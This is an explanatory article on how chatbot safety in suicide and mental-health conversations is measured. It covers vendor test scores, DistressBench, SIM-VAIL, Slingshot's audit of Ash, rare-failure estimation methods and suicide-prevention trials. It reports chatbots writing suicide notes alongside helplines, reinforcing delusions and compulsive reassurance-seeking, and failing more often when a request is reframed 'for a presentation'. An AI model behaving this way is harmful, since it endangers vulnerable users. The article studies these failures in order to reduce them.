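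Progress on a hard test can also differ from progress in real use. On OpenAI's test for psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, but OpenAI estimates that non-compliant replies on these topics fell by only 65% in actual use of ChatGPT. The two drops were closer for suicide and self-harm, at 61% on the test (from 23% to 9%) and an estimated 65% in actual use.

The 65% is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. Out of a million replies to suicidal users, the number of non-compliant ones could have fallen from 100,000 to 35,000, or from 1,000 to 350. OpenAI also defined compliance itself and used the same guidelines to train and grade the model. That is a reasonable way to build a chatbot, but a model trained on guidelines will do well when graded on them, even where they are wrong. The clinicians' 52% partly addresses this problem, although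 they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than with the earlier GPT-5.

Anthropic reports the share of responses or scenarios it judged appropriate in three kinds of test. The same model can look nearly perfect on one kind and quite poor on another.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single message showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
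| A conversation of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| A real conversation already under way | 36% | 73% | 91% |

For the last test, Anthropic took conversations that users had shared through its feedback button and had each model continue from the middle. Older models had written the earlier replies, sometimes badly. The new model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to recover from a bad one.

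Opus 4.1 seems almost as good as its successors on single messages, but it responded badly about seven times as often as Opus 4.5 on the real conversations. We can't say which test is hardest, because Opus 4.5 did better on the third than on the second, while Sonnet 4.5 did worse. Anthropic ran all three tests without Claude's usual system prompt, so the scores don't reflect one of the safeguards that its users have.

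### Similar scores, different meanings

The two companies that reported 91% for GPT-5 and 86% for Opus 4.5 used different conversations, graders and definitions of a good reply, so the higher score doesn't show that GPT-5 was safer. One test shows how much the scoring rule alone can affect a score.

Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, tested 25 models for the AI data company Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, none with more than five user messages. Each conversation has its own list of about ten criteria for a good reply, weighted from 1 to 20 by importance. A panel of three LLM judges decides by majority whether the chatbot's final reply met each one:

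score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

For example, a reply that meets criteria with weights of 20 and 10 but misses another with a weight of 10 scores 30/40, or 75%.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. If a reply had to meet every criterion to pass, the best model would have scored 40.4% and the median would have been 2.3%. Neither scoring rule is wrong, but the choice between them determines whether the same replies make the median chatbot look fairly good or very poor.

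The clinicians' replies scored 98.7%, but a language model that had been given the list of criteria drafted them, and clinicians then revised the drafts. The chatbots had to answer without seeing the list, and we don't know how a clinician would score without it.

Nix's report in TIME that chatbots often fail to refer people to resources appears to describe this study. Models missed at least one recommended step towards help in 35.3% of the conversations where they met every criterion for recognising the crisis. But a chatbot can miss a step by naming a general crisis line when the clinician wanted a more specific service. Of the conversations with a missed step, 18% offered no human help in the final reply and 5.5% offered none at any point. So chatbots offered no route to human help in about 2% of the conversations where they recognised the crisis, which is still worrying but much less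 common than the headline suggests.

Tests also differ in conversation length. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test by the company Mpathic, in which clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. The leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was subtle or built up slowly. Nearly all of the longer conversations in DistressBench have just three user messages, so a chatbot that only goes wrong on the tenth could do well on DistressBench and badly on Mpathic's test.

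### When a reply with a helpline does harm

Some tests give a chatbot credit for mentioning a helpline, but a reply that mentions one can still cause harm. Transluce measured 14 behaviours in dozens of models. The leading models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide outright. But Axios reports that most were too willing to help with farewell notes, suicide-related fiction and practical preparations for death, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Chatbots increasingly urged the user to seek support but supplied the material anyway.

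Sophie Rottenberg's ChatGPT log contains both a recommendation to call 988 and a suicide note. The log would pass a test that searched for a crisis line but fail one that looked for a suicide note. Failing it seems the better verdict, although a reply with both is probably still an improvement on the older chatbots that wrote such things without expressing any concern.

Kind replies can also do harm. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks a chatbot whether something is contaminated. The chatbot reassures them and they feel better for a while, but the relief makes them more likely to ask again, which keeps the disorder going. Each reply would look supportive if read in isolation. For a person with psychosis, the equivalent is a chatbot that sympathetically accepts their belief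 that the neighbours are spying on them.

Weilnhammer and colleagues' test, SIM-VAIL, combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times on nine chatbots, making 810 conversations of up to ten turns. An LLM judge scored every turn on 13 kinds of risk. Concerning behaviour was most common with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and it tended to build up over the conversation. Newer models were generally safer, except for xAI's Grok. They also found trade-offs, so a change that reduces one kind of harm may increase another, and a single safety score could hide this.

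These results don't show how often chatbots behave badly in ordinary conversations, because the model playing the user was set up to provoke bad behaviour. In the first version of the study, only one psychiatrist, a member of the team, checked the judge's scores. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), the version published in *Nature Medicine*, added a validation study with clinicians.

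### Slingshot's 20,000 conversations

The most direct way to avoid unrealistic users is to read what real users wrote. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) did this for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, and compared the results with Ash's scores on four published sets of test prompts.

Two of the test sets were so easy that Ash and OpenAI's models got nearly everything right. On a third, with ten prompts about suicide and self-harm repeated 100 times each, an LLM judge rated 0.4% of Ash's replies as harmful. The rate rose to 10% when the tester added that the answer was for a presentation. On the fourth, Ash gave a direct answer to 11.3% of questions about suicide. In 20,000 real conversations, the researchers found three failures, or 0.015%. They concluded that failure rates were far higher on the test sets than in real use.

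Many of the questions were harmless, such as how many people die by suicide each year, so the 11.3% isn't really a failure rate. Ash answered only 5% of the least risky questions, while GPT-5 answered all of them. On the riskiest questions, both almost never answered directly. Ash's overall figure is therefore low partly because it often didn't answer reasonable questions, which could be a fault in a mental health chatbot.

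In the audit of real conversations, a failure meant that a user raised suicide or self-harm and received no crisis resources. Most of the 20,000 conversations probably never mentioned either, so Ash could not fail in them, but it could fail on every prompt in the test sets about suicide. The researchers tested Ash's language model on its own but audited the complete product, which includes a separate risk detector that can show a banner. We would therefore expect fewer failures in the audit even if real users had typed the same messages as the testers.

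The conversations came from two random samples of 10,000 from users who had agreed to let researchers use their data. An LLM judge checked each conversation four times for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. If the judge flagged a conversation that the risk detector had missed, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
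| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, caught by the risk detector | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed by psychologists | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The separate detector missed all 80 confirmed cases in the table, but Ash's own replies gave crisis resources in 77 of them. This is good evidence for having two safeguards that work independently. Ash missed 3 of the 80 confirmed cases that the detector missed, or 3.8%, which is a more informative failure rate than 0.015%. Stamatis and colleagues give a third figure of 0.38%, which is 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged.

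The review rule changed between the two samples, so the fall from three failures to none doesn't show that Ash improved. In December, the psychologists didn't read conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice, which are likely to be the ambiguous ones. In one of the September failures, the user's only sign of risk was the abbreviation "SH", probably for self-harm, in the last message. A judge could easily flag that conversation on one run and pass it on the next three, and in that case nobody would have read it under the December rule.

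Nobody read the 19,200 conversations that didn't meet the threshold for a flag, either. If Ash failed to respond to a risk in one in 1,000 of them, there would be about 19 more failures, bringing the total to about 22 instead of three. Stamatis and colleagues accept that their figure is a lower bound. The judge and the detector might also miss the same risks, since both use language models to recognise them. Psychologists could read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, although finding no failures in a few hundred would not rule out a rate of one in 1,000.

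The audit also counted a conversation as a success once crisis resources appeared. Psychologists didn't read the 456 conversations that the detector had caught, so they would have missed a harmful reply beneath a crisis banner. The researchers didn't count false alarms either. But one of the three failures may have been a good conversation. Ash helped a user resist an urge to self-harm without mentioning a crisis line. The user had received crisis resources a week earlier and left a comment thanking Ash.

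Asking for consent was right, but it limits who is in the sample. People who let researchers read their conversations may be happier with Ash or less secretive than those who refuse, and we can't tell how Ash's failure rate differs between the two groups. People who choose a mental health app may also talk about suicide more openly than people who mention it to ChatGPT while using it for something else, such as homework.

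Four of the six authors, including the first, work for Slingshot, which benefits if readers believe Ash is safer than its test scores indicate. The company deserves credit for publishing the three failures and the change of rule, since nobody could make these criticisms otherwise. An audit would be more convincing if outside clinicians chose the sample, fixed the review rule in advance and read some of the conversations that no software had flagged.

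## How can failures too rare to appear in testing be estimated?

The Slingshot audit found no missed suicide cases in 20,000 conversations, but that doesn't show that Ash never misses one. A test without failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and the shorter the test, the higher that limit. When failures are too rare to appear in any practical test, researchers have to extrapolate from more common ones or deliberately make the rare failures occur more often.

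### The rule of three

Suppose a chatbot fails in a share p of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others. The chance of n conversations in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

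p ≈ 3 / n

If n trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out a failure rate of p with the same confidence therefore takes 3/p trials without a failure.

For scale, the table adds the cost of a VERA-MH conversation, about $1.10, and the number of messages ChatGPT reportedly receives each day, 2.5 billion. The second figure comes from *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). The last column is only illustrative, because most messages give a chatbot no opportunity to fail.

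| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost at $1.10 each | Failures a day in 2.5 billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3,300 | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $330,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $33 million | 250 |

A chatbot also has to be much better than the target to pass. If its true failure rate were 1 in 20 million, half the rate in the last row, it would still have a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30 million trials. After one failure, the developer would need about 47 million trials in total to support the same claim.

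The trials also have to resemble real use. A developer could run VERA-MH's 100 personas 300,000 times each and get 30 million conversations, but the limit would apply only to those 100 personas.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. Stamatis and colleagues report that Ash missed suicide risk in 0 out of 20,000 conversations. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its miss rate is 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700 conversations. But the right denominator is the number of conversations in which the user was at risk, since Ash had no risk to miss in the others. Adding the 456 that the separate detector caught to the 80 that psychologists confirmed gives at most 536 conversations with a known risk, which raises the upper limit to 3/536, or 0.56%.

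Even 0.56% is optimistic. The 536 include self-harm without suicidal intent, which Stamatis and colleagues don't count separately. If half concerned suicide, the limit would be 1.1%. The calculation also assumes the detector was right about all 456, which the psychologists didn't check.

If ChatGPT missed 0.56% of the 1.2 million users a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, it would miss about 6,700 people a week. To bring the upper limit on Ash's miss rate down to 1 in 10,000, Slingshot would need 30,000 at-risk conversations without a miss. If at-risk conversations were as common as they were in the audit, Slingshot would have to sample about 1.1 million conversations to find that many.

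### Aircraft and driverless cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software whose catastrophic failure rate must be below one per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this limit takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

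*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates how likely software is to keep working after it has run for some time without failing. If we begin with no opinion about the failure rate and the software runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will survive another s hours is t / (t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 9% chance of surviving the next 10,000. Anyone who wants to claim more needs very strong evidence of reliability from other sources.

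*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to test their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

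Chatbot developers have an advantage over car makers because they can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once. ChatGPT receives 30 million messages about every 17 minutes. But somebody has to grade the replies. If an LLM judge wrongly marked one good reply in 1,000 as a failure, it would produce about 30,000 false failures in 30 million trials, and clinicians would have to separate any real failures from them. The developer would also have to repeat the testing for each new model, since a clean record for the old one doesn't carry over.

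### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words partly at random, as usual, and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

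A prompt's probability of failure is therefore more informative than whether it failed once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used these probabilities to forecast failures that hadn't yet happened. Much of the danger after release comes from the few worst prompts, and the worst of a million prompts will usually be more dangerous than the worst of a thousand. The paper found that the highest probability of failure rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows.

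Their method begins by measuring the failure probability p of each test prompt and converting it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

More dangerous prompts have higher scores. The method then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line:

ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = a × ψ + b

To forecast the failure probability of the worst of n prompts, the method extends the line to a share of 1/n and converts the score at that point back into a probability. The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. It implies that the logarithm of the worst prompt's failure probability shrinks toward zero by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

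For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 fails once in a million tries (10^−6) and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have an exponent of 2.7, or a failure rate of 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 will have an exponent of 1.8, or a failure rate of 1.7%. A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts, once each, would probably have seen no failures.

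Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. But the method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that.

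The forecasts are sensitive to luck because they depend on only ten prompts. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would mean a factor of a million. Most of their tests also measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of saying the same thing. Above all, they assumed that prompts after release would be like the test prompts. If people in crisis write things that no tester thought of, the extrapolation won't account for them.

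### Borrowing failures from a less safe model

Importance sampling estimates a rare failure by studying a model that fails more often. Angell and colleagues take the model they want to test, make a less safe version, and collect replies from that version. They then give each harmful reply a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. With k replies, the estimate is:

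failure rate ≈ (sum of the weights of the harmful replies) / k

Suppose the less safe version gives 100 harmful replies out of 500, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those 100. The original's estimated failure rate is then 100 × (1/2,000) / 500 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from the original would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

Angell and colleagues make the less safe version by recording the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, averaging the difference, and adding some of it back while the model is writing. They can also blend the two versions' word choices, or switch to the original after the first few words, to stop the versions from drifting too far apart. On five open models, importance sampling matched the results of brute-force testing while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

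This efficiency let the researchers examine how much wording matters. They had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. The model Phi-4 had an estimated failure rate of 5 in a trillion on one request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, but 1.5 in 1,000 on a paraphrase of it. A very low failure rate for one wording of a suicidal message is therefore poor evidence about how a chatbot will respond to a different wording.

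Importance sampling fails when the less safe model goes wrong in different ways from the original. If a chatbot's rare failure is to write a farewell note, but the less safe version only gives cruel replies, the estimate will leave out the notes, and the results won't show that anything is missing. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that older importance-sampling methods, which searched for inputs that trigger a failure, often found none and estimated the failure rate as zero, which makes a model look perfectly safe. The true rates were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

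Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, try to avoid this problem by extrapolating instead of reweighting. They start with a model before and after safety training. The training changed the probability of each possible next word, and ALE reverses the change and then keeps going in the same direction, so that the model becomes less safe than it was to begin with. In their main example, a coding model was supposed to compare two passwords without leaking information. After they pushed it 4.5 steps beyond the untrained model, it failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts. From the word probabilities in those failures, ALE calculates how fast the failure rate is changing at that point, and then follows the trend back to the safe model:

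failure rate of the safe model ≈ failure rate measured × e^(−slope × steps back)

For example, with a hypothetical slope of 1.6, extrapolating back 5.5 steps from a measured rate of 12% gives an estimate of about 1 in 55,000. Of 41 estimates made this way, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate that Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly, for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. When failures took several forms, ALE avoided some large errors that reweighting produced. But ALE relies on the slope staying roughly constant all the way back, and the effect of a small error in the slope grows with every step. The failures tested were also in computer code, which software can check automatically. It is much harder to judge whether a reply to a suicidal person is harmful.

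These methods require access to the model's internals, or at least to its word probabilities, so outside researchers can't use them on most commercial chatbots. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that such methods deliberately cause many failures, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. A developer can run them on simulated users without hurting anyone, but couldn't responsibly try a less safe model on real people in crisis.

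### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Multilevel splitting leaves the model as it is and concentrates on the attempts that come closest to failing. If a failure requires passing through several stages, its probability is:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(failure, given the last stage)

If an event requires seven successive stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance of being passed once reached, its probability is 1 in 10 million, but a few hundred attempts at each stage are enough to estimate that stage's probability.

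*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots write extremely long answers. The method sends a set of prompts, keeps the ones with the longest answers, and makes small changes to them. It rejects any change that brings the answer below the current length cut-off, then raises the cut-off and repeats. Suppose each round keeps the top tenth and, after three rounds, 40 of 200 answers are over the final limit. The estimated probability is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

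The method needs only the chatbot's answers, so Eshra and colleagues could use it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as on ten open models. But a computer generated the prompts from a mathematical distribution, and they don't resemble what real users write. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are for comparing models, not for estimating how often anything happens in real use. Length is also an unusually convenient measure of severity, because an answer of 5,000 words is clearly closer to 10,000 than an answer of 50 words is. For a failure such as writing a suicide note, it's less clear how to measure how close an answer came.

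Liu and colleagues split replies while the model is still writing them. They start with many unfinished replies of equal weight and pause at intervals to sort them into groups. Every group then gets about the same number of copies, which share the group's total weight. For example, if 95 of 100 unfinished stories are bland and five are menacing, the next set has 50 of each, with a weight of 0.019 for each bland story and 0.001 for each menacing one. If one menacing story ends up toxic, the estimate is its weight, or 0.1%. With 100 stories sampled the usual way, the lowest estimate above zero is 1%.

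The estimates are right on average however the groups are chosen, but bad groups make them useless in practice. Liu and colleagues tested a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. With random groups, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero. Grouping unfinished stories by how toxic they were so far did worse than ordinary sampling, because the first few words reveal little about the ending. A chatbot might begin "I'm so sorry you're feeling this way" whether or not it goes on to write the note. The best method grouped stories by the model's internal activity at first and by toxicity later. It only halved the number of samples needed, and estimates from single runs still varied widely.

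Splitting has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes, as it might after clinicians revise their guidelines. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story after collecting the samples, which raised the true rate to 1 in 3,500. Splitting estimated almost exactly that rate from the old samples. Two methods that had aimed their sampling at the original definition estimated about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 9,000, because they had rarely generated the stories that counted as toxic only under the new definition.

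Parulekar and Liu estimated the rarest events, with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. They split the model's internal activity instead of its text, which produced far fewer estimates of zero than the older methods. But the models had only one to four layers, compared with dozens in a commercial chatbot, and the event was the choice of a single unlikely word. The method can also find patterns of internal activity that no actual text would cause. They say their estimates do not certify that a model is safe. The estimates were also hard to check, because the true rates came from 4.3 billion runs of each model, in which an event with a probability of 1 in a billion happened only about four times.

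The need for a severity scale is a difficulty for importance sampling too. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rewrote the endings of children's stories, favouring versions that were harder to read, and then corrected for the bias this introduced. With the same amount of text, they could estimate far lower probabilities than ordinary sampling could. Readability varies smoothly, but Dorman and colleagues say that for behaviour that is nearly always absent, researchers would need a substitute measure that rises gradually as outputs get closer to the behaviour.

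These calculations don't correct for unrealistic prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes taking real conversations with earlier models, removing identifying details, and having a new model write the next reply. The developer can publish the failure rate it expects and compare it with the rate after release. But this is still ordinary sampling, and Eshra and colleagues note that it loses precision when failures are rare enough. A developer could combine the two approaches by using importance sampling on real conversations about suicide. That would give a realistic estimate for the next reply, but not for how the user would respond.

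### Catastrophes that have never happened

Suicide is rare for any one user, but researchers can study hundreds of thousands of deaths a year. Developers also worry about disasters with almost no record, such as a chatbot helping someone to kill thousands of people with a biological weapon. If no such attack has happened in the four years since ChatGPT's release, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.75 attacks a year, or one every 16 months, which is too high to be reassuring. Even that limit assumes that the risk stays constant, but each new model may be able to help with things that the last one couldn't.

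Near misses can provide some evidence. If a developer bans a user who was seeking help with a weapon, investigators can find out which safeguards failed and which one worked. But we can't estimate the number of disasters from near misses without knowing how many near misses to expect for each disaster. We know that US adults make about 45 suicide attempts for each suicide because officials count the deaths and survey people about attempts. Nobody knows the ratio of failed to successful mass-casualty attacks. A rise in reported near misses could also mean that developers are getting better at catching them.

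The alternative is to estimate each link in the chain of events that leads to a disaster:

P(disaster) = P(someone tries) × P(the chatbot helps, given that they try) × P(the help supplies what they lacked, given that it helps) × P(the attack works, given all of that)

Researchers can study some of these links separately. Jones and colleagues, for example, forecast whether any of a large number of requests will get dangerous information out of a model. The formula is correct only if each probability applies to the cases that got past the earlier links. People often use the average over all cases instead, which gives the same result only if the links are independent.

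Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards can greatly underestimate the risk that they all fail. Suppose a developer has three safeguards against dangerous requests, and each fails 1% of the time. Multiplying puts the risk that all three fail at 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But suppose also that one attempt in 1,000 comes from an expert who can beat each safeguard 90% of the time. Those attempts alone put the risk at 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1 in 1,400, which is about 700 times the first estimate. Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each can still have an average failure rate of exactly 1%.

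Dependence between the factors can also make their product too high. If the people who most want to cause a massacre tend to be the least capable of it, multiplying average motive by average skill will overestimate the danger.

Butler and Finelli saw this problem in aircraft that run several separately written programs and let them outvote a faulty one. The programs can fail together because different programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. Testing whether they fail independently is no easier than testing the whole system. To show that two safeguards, each with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, fail together less than once in a million attempts, a developer would need 3 million attempts without a joint failure. Without assuming independence, we can only conclude that the safeguards all fail together no more often than the most reliable one fails. For the three safeguards in the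 example, that limit is 1%.

A better approach is to test each safeguard on the cases that got past the one before. In the Slingshot audit, psychologists did this by checking Ash's replies in conversations that the separate detector had missed. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user whose private code used shapes and colours to refer to self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The detector missed messages written only in the code, but Ash interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources. Two safeguards are less likely to fail together when they have different weaknesses, as these did.

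Developers can also test refusals and detectors this way for weapons, using experts posing as attackers, but they can't let anyone continue to the last link to find out whether the weapon works. They can measure whether a chatbot helps novices with a harmless laboratory task, but someone still has to judge how far the result applies to a real attack. If that judgement is wrong by a factor of 100, the estimate for the whole chain is too, no matter how many refusals the developer has tested.

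## Could a randomised trial show that a safeguard prevents deaths?

The most direct way to find out whether a safeguard prevents suicides is to give it to some users and not to others, then count the deaths in each group. Users have to be assigned at random, because people who get help usually differ from people who don't. *A randomized controlled trial of postcrisis suicide prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) followed patients who had been in hospital in San Francisco because they were depressed or suicidal. Within five years, 6.2% of the patients who accepted further treatment had died by suicide, compared with 4.6% of a group who declined or quit treatment and heard nothing more from the researchers. Motto and Bostrom suspected that the patients who accepted treatment were more seriously ill, so the treatment itself probably didn't cause the higher death rate.

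Random assignment removes this problem, except for differences due to chance. Those differences shrink as the trial gets bigger, and a trial must be very large when the outcome is as rare as suicide.

### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They count an effect as detected if it is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that a difference at least as large as the one observed would turn up less than 5% of the time if the treatment did nothing.

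Let n be the number of people in each group, p1 the share who die without the safeguard, and p2 the share who die with it. When deaths are rare, chance makes the measured difference between the two rates vary by about √((p1 + p2) / n), its standard error. A significant difference is at least 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of getting one, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all:

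p1 − p2 = 2.8 × √((p1 + p2) / n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the approximate sample size per group:

n = 7.84 × (p1 + p2) / (p1 − p2)²

If a safeguard prevents a fifth of suicides in a population where 14 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year, p1 is 0.00014, p2 is 0.000112, and n is about 2.5 million people per group, followed for a year. For the same proportional reduction in a high-risk population where 0.3% die by suicide each year, p1 is 0.003, p2 is 0.0024, and n is about 118,000 per group.

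Both trials would observe the same number of deaths, about 353 without the safeguard and 282 with it. The power depends on the number of deaths, and a high-risk population just supplies them from fewer people. It also depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| Reduction in suicides | Deaths needed in the group without the safeguard | People per group at 14 per 100,000 | People per group at 0.3% |
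|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 340,000 | 16,000 |
| 20% | 353 | 2.5 million | 118,000 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 11 million | 500,000 |
| 5% | 6,100 | 44 million | 2 million |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the size of the trial.

### Letters and phone calls

None of the suicide prevention trials described below came close to 353 deaths in one group. Motto and Bostrom's trial began with the 843 patients who had refused further treatment or given it up within 30 days. The researchers randomly assigned 389 of them to receive 24 short letters over five years from the staff member who had interviewed them in hospital. The letters said the writer hoped things were going well and asked for nothing. About a quarter of the patients wrote back warmly, and 11 asked for the letters to stop.

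After five years, 15 of the patients who were sent letters (3.9%) and 21 of the 454 others (4.6%) had died by suicide. That difference could easily be due to chance. Motto and Bostrom found a significant difference only over the first two years, when about 1.7% of the letter group and 3.6% of the others died by suicide. Even that result came from a one-tailed test, which tests only for benefit and not for harm. On the usual two-tailed test, the p-value would have been about 0.09, which is not significant. After 15 years, the suicide rate was slightly higher in the letter group (25 deaths, 6.4%) than among the others (26 deaths, 5.7%).

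The letters may still have helped. The gap was widest when they came most often and closed after they stopped, as we would expect if they worked. But there were too few deaths in the trial to rule out chance.

*Effectiveness of brief intervention and contact for suicide attempters* (Fleischmann, Bertolote and colleagues, 2008) reported a much more impressive result from a World Health Organization trial in Brazil, India, Sri Lanka, Iran and China. The trial randomly assigned 1,867 people who had come to emergency departments after a suicide attempt. One group got usual care, which was often just treatment for their physical injuries. The other also got an hour-long conversation about suicidal behaviour and where to find help, then nine phone calls or visits over 18 months. Two people in the contact group died by suicide, compared with 18 in usual care.

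The researchers lost track of 5.4% of the contact group and 12.5% of the usual-care group. These losses probably don't explain the result. Even if none of the 118 people missing from usual care had died by suicide, 16 of the 50 missing from the contact group would have to have done so to erase the difference. The people missing from usual care were also probably at higher risk, since 83 of the 118 had put their lives in danger in the original attempt, compared with 10 of the 50 missing from the contact group.

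A bigger worry is that the researchers learned most causes of death from relatives, because some sites had no usable official records. The contact group had fewer suicides but more deaths from other causes, nine against four in usual care. That could be chance, or some families in the contact group may have reported a suicide as something else. Counting every death avoids this problem and gives 11 against 22, a reduction of half rather than nine-tenths. The programme also seems to have had no overall effect on repeat attempts, according to *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt*, which is odd if it nearly eliminated suicide deaths.

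### Lithium and online skills training

Doctors have believed for decades that lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, prevents suicide. Katz, Rogers and colleagues planned to test this in 1,862 US veterans who had recently attempted suicide or been hospitalised to prevent an attempt (*Lithium Treatment in the Prevention of Repeat Suicide-Related Outcomes in Veterans*, 2021). Half would get lithium and half a placebo, and neither the veterans nor their doctors would know which.

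After 43 months, the trial was far behind schedule. A monitoring committee calculated that, with two more years of recruitment at the same pace, it would have less than a 10% chance of finding the benefit it was designed to detect. The trial stopped with 519 veterans enrolled. Suicide attempts, hospital stays to prevent suicide and similar events had occurred in 65 of the 255 on lithium and 62 of the 264 on placebo. One veteran on lithium and two on placebo died by suicide.

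Katz and colleagues concluded that adding lithium to veterans' existing treatment was unlikely to prevent this broad set of events, but they couldn't say whether it prevents deaths. Only 17% of participants took at least 80% of their pills, so the trial was a weak test of the drug itself. Recruitment was slow partly because many clinicians thought lithium's effectiveness was already established.

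Gregory Simon, who also led the study of suicide risk after outpatient visits, ran a trial ten times larger than any of these. In *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), his team randomly divided 18,882 patients from four US health systems into three groups. All had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. A third continued with usual care. Another third were offered care management, in which staff regularly checked their risk and helped them get treatment. The rest were offered online training in four skills for coping with painful emotions, such as mindfulness and slow breathing, with encouraging messages from a coach.

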